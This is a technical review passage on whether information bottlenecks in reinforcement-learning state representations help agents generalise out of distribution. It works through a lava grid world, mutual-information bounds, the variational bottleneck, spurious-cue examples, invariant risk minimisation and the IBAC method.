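# Information bottlenecks in state representations and out-of-distribution generalisation in reinforcement learning

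## States, bottlenecks and kinds of generalisation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most current agents use a neural network to turn what they observe, such as an image or a list of sensor readings, into an internal representation from which they choose their actions. These agents often do well on the tasks they trained on but poorly on similar ones. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which slight changes to a level, or a new random seed, made a trained agent fail. One proposed remedy is an information bottleneck, which restricts how much of the observation can pass into or through the representation. The idea is that an agent restricted in this way will keep the features that still work outside the training tasks.

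The proposal is hard to judge as stated because researchers use "bottleneck" for at least four restrictions on different quantities, and "generalisation" for tests that vary widely in difficulty.

### An agent, some lava and a goal

*A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses an 8 by 8 grid world simple enough to illustrate all the basic definitions. The agent occupies one cell and faces one of four directions. At each step it turns left, turns right or moves forward. Some cells hold lava. Stepping into lava ends the episode (one run of the game from start to finish) with no reward, while reaching the goal cell ends it with a reward of 1. Every episode takes place on a new level. In training, the agent starts on the left or right edge, the goal lies somewhere on the opposite edge, and lava appears at random in between.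 A difficulty parameter, set to 0.35, controls how likely each cell is to hold lava.

Researchers formalise such a world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future. On the lava grid, a state is the agent's cell and heading, plus the positions of the goal and the lava.

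A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Its value function v(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows the policy, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal on its tenth action earns 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and one that walks into lava earns nothing. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

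The agent usually receives an observation, such as an image, and has to work out the state for itself. The encoder is the part of the network that maps the observation to a latent state, the internal representation that the agent uses to act, predict or plan. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the trade-off in designing a latent state. Too much information can slow learning, while too little prevents the agent from learning the optimal policy. A latent state is sufficient for a task if it keeps everything the agent needs to act optimally. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) points out that a full copy of the input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not require the encoder to discard anything. A bottleneck limits how much information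 about the observation the latent state can keep.

### New levels, shifted levels and changed rules

Each lava level belongs to a family of levels. Kirk and colleagues describe such families as contextual Markov decision processes, in which a context, such as a random seed or a list of settings, determines the level and stays constant during an episode. The context can affect the layout, observations, rewards and transitions. Researchers train the agent on one set of contexts and test it on another. In a zero-shot test, the agent's parameters stay fixed, although an agent with a memory may still adapt within an episode.

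The mildest test of generalisation uses new levels from the training distribution. On the lava grid, these are left-to-right levels of difficulty 0.35 with lava arrangements the agent has not seen. In Procgen, a suite of arcade games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, then tests it on the full distribution from which those levels came. An agent that does well in training but badly on this test has probably memorised its training levels.

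A harder test changes the distribution of levels but keeps the underlying rules the same. Zhao and colleagues transposed their grid, so that the agent starts at the top or bottom edge, and varied the difficulty from 0.25 to 0.55. No observation from the test levels occurs in training, but lava still ends the episode and a forward move still advances the agent by one cell. This kind of test also includes changes of appearance, such as making the lava blue instead of orange but just as dangerous, provided that the agent could still infer the state from the image.

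The rules can also change. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) pairs the same grid with three sets of actions. In one set, the four actions move the agent up, down, left or right, whatever its heading. In another, they rotate the agent by some multiple of 90 degrees and then move it forward. If an agent trained with the first set then faced the second, the action that used to move it up would now have an effect that depends on its heading. The picture of the level would not show this change. The agent would have to discover the new rules during the episode or rely on behaviour that works under both sets, and a simpler description of the layout would not obviously help with either.

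"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) properly covers shifted levels and changed rules, but not new levels drawn from the training distribution. Published definitions of zero-shot testing do not always make this distinction in the same way. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) defines its setting by two disjoint sets of contexts from a single distribution. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines one distribution for training and another for evaluation, which allows any kind of shift. A reader therefore has to check what differed between training and test.

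Existing benchmarks also cover the kinds of change unevenly. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the states (in practice, mostly the layout), 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics, and many vary more than one of these. Only one environment varies the dynamics alone, so researchers can rarely isolate the effect of changing them.

Many papers report the generalisation gap, which is the return on the training levels minus the return on the test levels. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, so Kirk and colleagues recommend performance on the test levels as the main measure. This matters particularly for bottlenecks, which can narrow the gap just by making the agent worse at its training levels.

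### Vectors, sets and attention

Most deep reinforcement learning agents use a vectorised representation, in which the latent state is one vector of fixed length with no built-in division into objects. A set-based representation is an unordered collection of vectors. On the lava grid, Zhao and colleagues treat every cell as an object, even empty floor, so the latent state is a set of 64 vectors, each with some features and a tag for its position. Other networks have to find the objects in an image themselves. A slot is a vector that such a network has learned to bind to one object.

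A network that processes a set of vectors should give the same output whatever their order. This property is called permutation invariance. A network has it if it applies the same function to every vector and adds up the results, because swapping two vectors does not change the sum. The position of a lava cell then affects the output only through its tag.

Attention lets a network weigh some objects in a set more heavily than others. The network computes a query vector q and, for each object i, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It scores each object by how well its key matches the query, usually as q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the dimension of the keys. It then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Ordinary attention gives every object some weight. Top-k attention keeps the k largest weights, sets the others to zero and rescales the remaining weights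 to sum to 1.

### Four ways to narrow a latent state

In a lava level, the agent's cell accounts for at most 6 bits of information (64 possibilities), its heading for 2 and the goal for 4 (16 cells along two edges). If each of the 48 cells between those edges held lava independently with probability 0.35, the lava map would add about 45 bits. A complete description of the state thus takes around 57 bits, whereas specifying the best next action, one of three, takes less than 2. A bottleneck can therefore discard much of the state information, and the four kinds do so in different ways.

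An information penalty charges the encoder for every bit it passes on. The quantity it charges for is the mutual information I(S;Z) between the state S and the latent state Z, which is the number of bits that knowing one tells you, on average, about the other:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(s,z) log₂ [ p(s,z) / (p(s) p(z)) ]

A latent state that encodes only whether the goal is on the left or right edge carries 1 bit of information if both are equally likely. If noise flips the encoded value one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) showed how to train a neural network with an approximate limit on this information, using a weight β to set the trade-off between compression and usefulness. Because mutual information is an average over states, the encoder can use many bits next to lava and almost none on open floor.

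Latent width is the number of dimensions in the latent vector. In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) place a fixed projection after the encoder, which reduces 256 numbers to 4 in a typical configuration. They call this a "strict k-dimensional information bottleneck", but limiting the number of dimensions does not limit the number of bits. For example, the lava map can be written as a string of 48 zeros and ones, and a single dimension can hold the entire string as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that, more generally, a network without noise can encode its whole input in arbitrarily fine variations of its features. The mutual information between input and features then stays at its maximum for discrete inputs and is infinite for continuous ones, whatever the network has learned. A narrow width may well still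 constrain an agent in practice by restricting the geometry of the code, since later layers would struggle to unpack such a dense one.

A wide vector can also carry little information. For example, a vector of 256 numbers that all equal 1 when the goal is on the left and 0 when it is on the right carries only 1 bit. In *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of 500-dimensional observations whose shared structure had four dimensions but only 2 bits of information in total. Adding noise to the observations lowered the estimated information but did not change the estimated number of dimensions.

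An information penalty also relies on noise to be effective. The encoder outputs a distribution over latent vectors, and the agent acts on a random draw from it, so each state corresponds to a small cloud of points in the latent space. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) explains that mutual information falls when these clouds overlap and the inputs become harder to tell apart. On the lava grid, overlap is harmless only between states that require the same move.

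Discrete codes restrict the latent state to a limited set of learned symbols. With 64 symbols, the latent state can carry at most 6 bits, however long the vector representing each symbol is. Six bits could identify the agent's cell or sort all states into 64 types of situation, but not both. An encoder may also emit several symbols at once. Zhao uses a bundle of categorical variables in this way, and m variables with K values each can carry up to m log₂ K bits. This limit is the same for every state, so using fewer bits on open floor does not let the encoder exceed it beside lava.

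Object selection leaves the latent state intact but limits how much of it one computation can use. For instance, the object-selecting planner of Zhao and colleagues uses top-k attention to pick 8 of the 64 cell vectors, and predicts the effect of an action from those 8. This caps the number of cells that each prediction can use, but it is a loose limit on bits. There are more than four billion ways to choose 8 cells out of 64, so the choice alone could convey 32 bits, in addition to what the chosen vectors contain. The other 56 cells also stay in the latent state, where the next prediction can use them. A good result with 8 selected objects is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a penalty on bits.

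### Planning before acting and planning during training

Some agents also learn a model of their world, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the usual distinction between two ways of planning with such a model. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to look ahead before each action. On the lava grid, with three actions available, looking two steps ahead means comparing up to nine sequences and taking the first step of the most promising one. In background planning, the agent uses the model during training to learn a better policy or value function. The classic example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991. A Dyna agent trains on transitions generated by its model alongside real ones and, at test time, acts without looking ahead.

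Zhao and colleagues expect decision-time planning to cope better with shifted levels than Dyna-style background planning. Dyna typically simulates transitions from states the agent has already visited, which ties its value estimates to the training distribution, and model errors also affect those estimates. Zhao and colleagues instead train their planner's value estimates on real data only and use the model just to look ahead. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that decision-time planning does worse than background planning in the classical versions of both, but can match or beat it in modern versions, including when the task changes. So when a planning agent with a bottleneck does well on unfamiliar levels, some of the gain may come from the style of planning. Separating that effect from the bottleneck's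 requires a comparison with the same planner without the bottleneck.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis to be tested is that a narrow bottleneck forces an agent to keep compact features, and that these features transfer to situations outside its training. Zhao and colleagues write that, for this to work, the ignored variables must be "different and yet still irrelevant" in the new situation. On the lava grid, the immediate result of a forward move depends only on the agent's own cell and the cell in front of it. The other 62 cells can change without affecting that result, so a model that has learned to ignore them will predict the move correctly on a transposed level it has never seen. If the hypothesis holds, an agent with a bottleneck should get more reward on shifted levels than an otherwise identical agent without one, and loosening the bottleneck should reduce the advantage.

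## Why compression should help, and where the argument stops

The case for bottlenecks starts from a definition of relevance. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) pointed out that which details of a signal can be dropped depends on what the signal is for. A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps every word, but it is useless for recognising the speaker's voice. They therefore introduced a second variable, such as the words or the speaker's identity, and defined relevant information as the information the signal provides about that variable.

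### The objective

Call the input X, the latent state Z and the variable to predict Y. For an agent, X is the state or observation, and Y might be the best action. The information bottleneck objective looks for an encoder that keeps I(X;Z) small and I(Z;Y) large:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

The weight β sets how much information about Y an extra bit about the input must add to be worth passing on. At β = 0.1, it must add at least 0.1 bits. Tishby and colleagues put the weight on the other term, so a large β means little compression in their paper but a lot here. Both conventions are still in use.

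An encoder cannot add information about Y that the input lacks, so I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Y). This is the data-processing inequality, which *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) lists among its preliminaries for developing control-sufficient representations for contextual policies. When the two quantities are equal, the encoder has kept all the input's information about Y. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines a sufficient representation by an equivalent condition, I(X;Y|Z) = 0, which means that X provides no further information about Y once Z is known. The minimal sufficient representation is the one with the smallest I(X;Z), and a bottleneck with a well-chosen β should come close to it.

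Tishby and colleagues also worked out which inputs the best encoder merges. Their solution uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL[p‖q], which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p and is zero only if they match. With β in their convention, the solution is

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

An input x is therefore likely to receive code z if x and z imply similar predictions about Y. If Y is the best next move on the lava grid, two states that differ only in the lava behind the agent can usually share a code, so the rest of the network can handle a new arrangement of that lava without further training.

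The solution depends, however, on the joint distribution p(x,y), which Tishby and colleagues take as given. For a trained agent, this is the distribution of its training levels. An optimal code for the lava grid only has to distinguish the 16 goal positions that occur in training, and the objective does not determine how the encoder will treat the new goal positions of a transposed level.

### A penalty that a network can learn from

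Computing mutual information exactly requires p(z), the distribution of latent states averaged over all inputs, and p(y|z), the true probability of each target given a latent state. Neither is practical to compute for a neural network that takes images as input. The variational method of Alemi and Fischer replaces each with an approximation, and the resulting error in the mutual information estimate has a known direction.

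For each latent dimension, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the sampled value is z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. Because the distribution of ε does not depend on the network's parameters, gradients can backpropagate through z to μ and σ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them.

A second network, the decoder q(y|z), then predicts the target from the draw. For any decoder,

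I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

where H(Y) is the entropy of the target, which training cannot change. The two sides differ by the average KL divergence between the true p(y|z) and the decoder's guess. Improving the decoder's predictions therefore raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y).

The remaining term needs an upper bound, which comes from a prior r(z), a fixed distribution over latent states that is usually a standard normal. Mutual information is the average divergence between the encoder's output for one input and its output over all inputs:

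I(X;Z) = E KL[p(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

Putting r(z) in place of the unknown p(z) gives

E KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] = I(X;Z) + KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]

The last term cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is never smaller than the mutual information, and pushing it down limits the bits that the encoder can pass. The complete loss is

E[−log q(y|z)] + β E KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

An encoder that outputs the prior for every input incurs no compression penalty but conveys no information about the input. To convey information, it has to move the mean away from zero or shrink the spread, and either change increases the penalty, measured in bits.

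The KL penalty is an upper bound on the information in the latent state, and it can be much higher than the actual amount. For example, a one-dimensional latent state might encode whether the goal is on the left or right edge, with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It can carry at most 1 bit about the side. The penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, or about 3.3 bits, because both distributions are narrow and centred far from zero, unlike the standard normal.

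Alemi and Fischer tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a latent width of 256. Their network misclassified 1.13% of test images at β = 0.001, against 1.38% for an equivalent network without the bottleneck. At smaller values of β, the test error exceeded the training error, a sign of overfitting. Near β = 0.01 the error rose sharply, because the latent carried less than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. The best results came with an information penalty of between 10 and 100 bits, well above this minimum. The gain was modest, and the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

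### What a small latent state guarantees on familiar data

Tishby's objective defines a good code for a known distribution, but a learner has only a sample. Generalisation theory studies how much worse the learner will do on fresh data, usually by putting an upper bound on the gap between the expected loss and the loss on n training examples. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that this gap is at most about the square root of 2^I(X;Z) / (2n). The intuition is that an encoder passing I(X;Z) bits sorts inputs into roughly 2^I(X;Z) groups, and the rest of the network needs enough examples to learn what to do with each group.

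The conjecture fails when the encoder learns from the same examples. An agent's encoder could memorise the best move for every state in its training levels and output only that move. With three possible moves, the latent state would carry at most 1.6 bits, but the encoder's output may be worthless on a new level. The encoder stores the memorised moves in its parameters, and a limit on I(X;Z) does not restrict how much information they hold.

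Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that covers this case. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

gap ≲ √[ ( I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; training data) ) / n ]

The first term is the superfluous information, which is what Z retains about the input beyond what it reveals about Y. Unlike I(X;Z), it can fall to zero without any loss of useful information. It also enters the bound directly instead of as an exponent, so 10 superfluous bits count as 10, not 1,024. The second term measures how strongly the learned encoder depends on its particular training set, and is large for the memorising encoder. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) likewise separates the classical theory, in which the encoder is fixed in advance, from the learned case, which needs another term for the information in the parameters.

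Kawaguchi and colleagues also estimated these quantities for trained networks and found that the estimates predicted the generalisation gap well. They describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control the gap, "although it is not the only or necessary way".

The theorem assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and it concerns the expected loss on that same distribution. New lava levels of difficulty 0.35 come from the training distribution, but transposed levels do not. The independence assumption also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because successive states in an episode depend on each other and on the agent's choices. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect a smaller gap on new levels from the training distribution, but no guarantee about shifted ones.

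### Bounds for new tasks

*A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Clauw, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, 2025) studies zero-shot transfer from several training tasks to new ones. It bounds the policy's generalisation error by the excess information in the latent state, meaning information that does not help to predict the policy. This excess resembles the superfluous information of Kawaguchi and colleagues, with the agent's actions as Y.

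Their framework includes two further measures to assess whether the tasks are similar enough for transfer. One compares the tasks' action distributions, rewards and dynamics, and needs no encoder. The other, Latent-Action Divergence, compares action distributions in the latent space to check whether the learned abstraction preserves behaviour that transfers. If the correct action in the same latent state is a left turn in training and a right turn at test, deleting excess information will not resolve the conflict.

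Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, allows the test tasks to come from a different distribution. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on n tasks so that it can adapt quickly to another, so its parameters change at test, unlike in a zero-shot test. Liu's bound on the drop in return is the sum of three terms:

√[2 D(P‖Q)] / (1−γ) + √[2 I(θ; tasks) / n] / (1−γ) + √[2 Σ I(φᵢ; taskᵢ | θ) / n] / (1−γ)

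Here P and Q are the training and test distributions of tasks, D is the KL divergence between them, θ denotes the shared parameters, and φᵢ denotes the parameters after adapting to task i. The first term does not depend on n, the number of training tasks, so collecting more tasks of the same kind cannot remove the effect of a mismatch between P and Q. More training tasks shrink the second term. The third can remain no matter how many tasks there are, because each adaptation retains some information about its own task.

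The discount factor magnifies the effect of the mismatch on the bound. Liu assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so with γ = 0.99 the return is at most 100. The bound allows the return to drop by 20 when the divergence is 0.02 nats. At half a nat it allows a drop of 100, so it no longer rules out any outcome.

Liu splits the divergence into shifts of the starting state, the dynamics and the reward, which shows where a mismatch arises. Any of these terms can be infinite. On the transposed lava grid, most of the training start positions never occur at test, which makes D(P‖Q) infinite and the bound vacuous. Liu therefore derives a separate result for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and face a subset of them at test. In that setting, adding training tasks unrelated to the target can weaken the guarantee.

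Liu's two information terms concern what the parameters retain about the training tasks, and the mismatch term is a property of the tasks. I(S;Z) is not one of Liu's terms. An information penalty may reduce what the parameters retain, but it cannot make the test tasks more like the training tasks.

### Blindfolded experts

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) applied the bottleneck to the teacher instead of the agent. They used behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. Their human experts saw only part of the scene, but the network trained on the full images. An expert who cannot see the solution has to search for it, and the researchers conjectured that this searching behaviour would transfer better than a route that suits only one task.

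Let I(T;Z) be the information about the task T that reaches the expert's own internal state Z, and let m be the number of demonstrated tasks. Part of the cloned policy's expected shortfall from optimal behaviour is then proportional to

√[ I(T;Z) / m ]

Halving the task information thus reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The remaining terms cover the expert's mistakes, imperfect copying and the number of demonstrations of each task. Blindfolding the expert helps only if they can still solve the task, since otherwise the term for their mistakes grows. The proof uses the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues and assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution.

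The first experiments used two Procgen games, maze and heist. Experts supplied 20 demonstrations on each of 200 levels. Blindfolded players saw only the area immediately around their character. In a set of 100 maze levels, they took 51.6 steps on average, against 28.6 for players who saw the whole maze. The policies cloned from the two groups did about equally well on the training levels. On unseen levels, the clone of the blindfolded players kept improving with training, while the other clone's score fell slightly. To check whether longer demonstrations alone could explain the difference, Zisselman and colleagues gave the clone of the players without blindfolds more than twice as many maze demonstrations, to match the total number of steps, and it still overfitted.

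In a second set of experiments, people steered a robot arm to push pegs of various shapes into matching holes. The blindfold was either a mask over the hole or random noise on every pixel of the expert's view. In one comparison, the researchers trained on a square and a star and tested on a plus and an ellipse. The table gives success rates.

| Expert's view | Expert | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
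|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The gains on new shapes are very large, and the decline at high noise fits the theory, because those experts often failed. But the network that controls the robot has no bottleneck. The experiment changed the behaviour it copied, and its memory let it reproduce a search. The results therefore support teaching an agent to explore, but they do not show whether a compressed latent state would have had the same effect. Someone also had to know what the mask should hide. Zisselman and colleagues note that each domain may need its own blindfold, and that too much or too little obstruction spoils the result.

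### A cue that works only in training

A small calculation shows what compression does when nobody supplies that knowledge. An agent has two actions, equally likely to be correct. In case A, it sees two cues. One is causal and points to the correct action 90% of the time, both in training and at test. The other is the background colour, which points to the correct action 95% of the time in training but 50% at test. The cues are independent given the correct action.

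The best one-bit code for the training data is the colour, which scores 95%. An agent without the one-bit limit, which sees both cues, should also follow colour whenever they disagree. In training, the probability that colour is right and the causal cue wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, while the probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. Both agents therefore score 95% in training and fall to 50% at test, while an agent that used only the causal cue would score 90% throughout.

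An information penalty removes the causal cue before colour. A code that carries only colour uses 1 bit and provides 0.71 bits about the correct action. Adding the causal cue requires a further 0.58 bits and provides only 0.12 more about the action. Once the penalty weight β exceeds about 0.2, the code with colour alone scores higher than the code with both cues.

The first term of the generalisation bound also favours the colour code, which has 0.29 bits of superfluous information given the correct action, compared with 0.47 for the causal code. Colour predicts what the trained policy does, so it is not simply excess information in the sense of Clauw and colleagues.

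Compression removes information that is irrelevant in training, which may not be the information that misleads at test. If colour had been right only half the time in training, even a light penalty would have removed it, and changing the colours later would have done no harm.

Case B adds a second causal cue, also right 90% of the time and independent of the others given the correct action. Two causal cues that agree outweigh colour, so the best rule is a majority vote of the three cues. In training, both causal cues are right 81% of the time. They disagree 18% of the time, and colour is then right in 95% of cases, so the vote's accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.95, or 98.1%. At test, colour is right only by chance when the causal cues disagree, so accuracy falls to 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.5, or 90%.

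| Case | What the agent may use | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One-bit code from both cues | 95% | 50% |
| A | Both cues, unrestricted | 95% | 50% |
| B | One-bit code from all three cues | 98.1% | 90% |
| B | All three cues, unrestricted | 98.1% | 90% |
| B | Any one cue | 95% | 50% |
| B | Any two cues | 95% | 50% |

The vote fits into one bit if the encoder can read all three cues before writing that bit. A selector limited to one cue has to choose before combining anything, and the best single cue in training is colour. Allowing it two cues does not help, because the best pair in training is colour and one causal cue, and the selector follows colour whenever they disagree. Limiting bits is therefore different from limiting inputs. In this case limiting inputs is harmful, whereas an agent with limited bits gets the same scores as the unrestricted agent. Case B generalises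 better than case A because the training data contain a second reliable cue.

### What control needs

A latent state can also fail by losing something the agent needs. Many methods train the encoder before the agent learns a task, by maximising some form of mutual information between successive latent states and actions. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) examined three common objectives of this kind, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

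They distinguish two levels of sufficiency. A latent state is π*-sufficient if any two states that share a code also share an optimal policy. It is Q*-sufficient if they also share the optimal value of every action (the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards). The first property lets an agent represent the best policy. The second also guarantees that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates these values, can find it. On the lava grid, a code of less than 2 bits for the best move is π*-sufficient. But it merges states near the goal with states far from it, which have different values, so an agent may need more bits to learn a policy than to store it.

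The three objectives differ in what they ask the latent state to predict.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ) | Yes |
| State-only information | I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ) | No |
| Inverse information | I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ given Zₜ) | No |

The counterexample for state-only information has four states and two actions. Two of the states, s₀ and s₃, can lead to the same two next states, but the agent needs opposite actions to reach the one with the reward. If the training data contain both actions equally often, s₀ and s₃ have the same distribution over next states, so an encoder can merge them and still maximise the objective. An agent that cannot tell them apart earns a return of 0.5 instead of the optimal 1.0.

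Maximising inverse information trains the encoder to reveal which action caused a change, so the encoder can ignore anything the agent does not control, even if the reward depends on it. In another small example from Rakelly and colleagues, the encoder merges two states that require different actions, which again halves the return. Training the latent state to predict the immediate reward as well does not fix this, because the merged states can have the same immediate reward but lead to different later rewards.

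The same failures appeared in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The researchers trained each encoder on 50,000 random transitions, froze it, and trained an agent on its output. The encoder trained with the inverse objective captured the fruit's position poorly, since the paddle does not affect the fruit, and its agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. When an encoder was trained on state-only information, the gripper's state could be recovered from its output only at chance level. Adding random coloured circles to the background widened the gap between the sufficient and insufficient objectives.

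Forward information worked in every version, but it keeps everything that is predictable, whether or not it is relevant. On a lava grid with a clock in the corner, it would keep the clock. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would be sufficient for every policy. If so, a designer who wants a compact latent state has to specify which tasks it is for and accept that it may fail on others.

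One way to specify the task is to measure the damage from compression in units of reward. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory from which Tishby and colleagues started, finds the fewest bits that keep a chosen measure of error below a limit. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses a measure that treats two state-action pairs as similar if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states. Earlier work by Abel and colleagues, which Rosas cites, used an expert's demonstrations for this purpose. Rosas proves that the error in the estimated values is at most

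(learning error + abstraction error) / (1−γ)

where the learning error comes from solving the simplified problem imperfectly, and the abstraction error from the simplification itself. This suggests learning with a coarse code and refining it once the learning error has fallen to the level of the abstraction error.

On three small benchmarks, this method reached optimal performance while keeping only part of the state and action information. The share it kept, measured as an effective number of state-action pairs, was 32% in Four Rooms, a navigation task, 16% in Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, and 13% in DoorKey, where the agent must first fetch a key. Methods that merge only exactly equivalent pairs kept 95%, 33% and 20%. This method could compress further because a policy can be optimal even if the value estimates behind it are slightly wrong. The results show that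 a task can be solved with a heavily compressed description, but they are not evidence about transfer, because each description was built for the task on which it was tested.

### Comparing environments

The colour problem in case A needs a different kind of remedy, because a single training distribution contains no sign that colour is unreliable, though several distributions might. Suppose the training data come equally from two environments. Colour is right 97% of the time in one and 93% in the other, while the causal cue is right 90% of the time in both. Colour is right 95% of the time in the pooled data, so a learner that ignores the division will rely on colour. A learner that compares the environments can detect that colour's reliability changes while the causal cue's does not.

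Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turns this comparison into a constraint by requiring that the same predictor, applied to the latent state, be optimal in every training environment. In the example, a latent state that includes colour fails a strict version of this test because colour is right more often in some environments than in others. The causal cue passes, and an agent that relies on it scores 90% in training and at test.

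*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) uses another two-feature problem to show that invariance is not always enough. The first feature, which is 0 or 1, determines the label. The second usually matches the first, but how often depends on the environment. A classifier could give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.9, and answer 1 if the total exceeds 0.95. It would make no errors in any training environment, so it would pass the invariance test, and adding more environments of this kind would not reveal that it relies on the second feature. If the second feature is 2 at test time while the first is 0, the total is 1.8 and the classifier wrongly answers 1.

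A bottleneck solves this problem by favouring the smaller code. The weighted total takes four values and so needs more than 1 bit, while the first feature alone needs exactly 1 bit and predicts the label just as well, so the bottleneck removes the second feature. This works because the first feature, which is causal, already contains everything the input reveals about the label, making the misleading second feature redundant. In case A, however, the causal cue is right only 90% of the time and colour adds information about the label in training, so compression keeps colour.

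Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear models and under suitable conditions, combining the invariance and bottleneck constraints works whether the causal features are fully or only partly informative. When they are partly informative, adding a bottleneck to ordinary training gives no such guarantee. Earlier experiments they describe, using coloured digits, are consistent with this distinction. Invariance alone improved on ordinary training by 50% when colour carried extra information about the label, but made no difference when the digit's shape already determined the label.

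The guarantees also have conditions. For linear classification, Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can ensure generalisation if the causal features take values at test outside their training range, because several rules may fit the training data equally well but give different predictions outside that range. The misleading features must also vary in reliability across the training environments, and the training examples must be labelled by environment. If colour gave the right answer exactly 95% of the time in every training level, an invariance constraint would provide no more basis than a bottleneck for rejecting it.

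## A penalty on bits in game-playing agents: Multiroom and CoinRun

Generalisation theory suggests that an information penalty should narrow the gap between performance on training levels and on new levels from the same distribution. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues tested this in game-playing agents in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019). Their method, Information Bottleneck Actor Critic (IBAC), applies the variational penalty to an actor-critic agent, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the value of each state. In IBAC, both take the same latent state as input. They trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for actor-critic agents.

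### Few states at the start of training

A supervised learner has all its data from the start, but a reinforcement learning agent has to collect its own. Early in training, it mostly sees states near its starting positions. On the lava grid, an agent that keeps dying after a few moves sees little beyond the cells near the starting edge. An accidental pattern in those few states can look like a useful cue. The training targets are also noisy then, because the policy and the critic are still changing. Igl and colleagues therefore expected compression to matter most early in training. They cite theoretical work showing that the less data a learner has, the more it should compress to get the best worst-case guarantee.

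They also acknowledge that compression "does not guarantee robustness" when the distribution shifts. They consider robustness a reasonable assumption in most environments, since physical laws, for example, stay the same. But a misleading background colour can stop working as a cue even if the rules never change.

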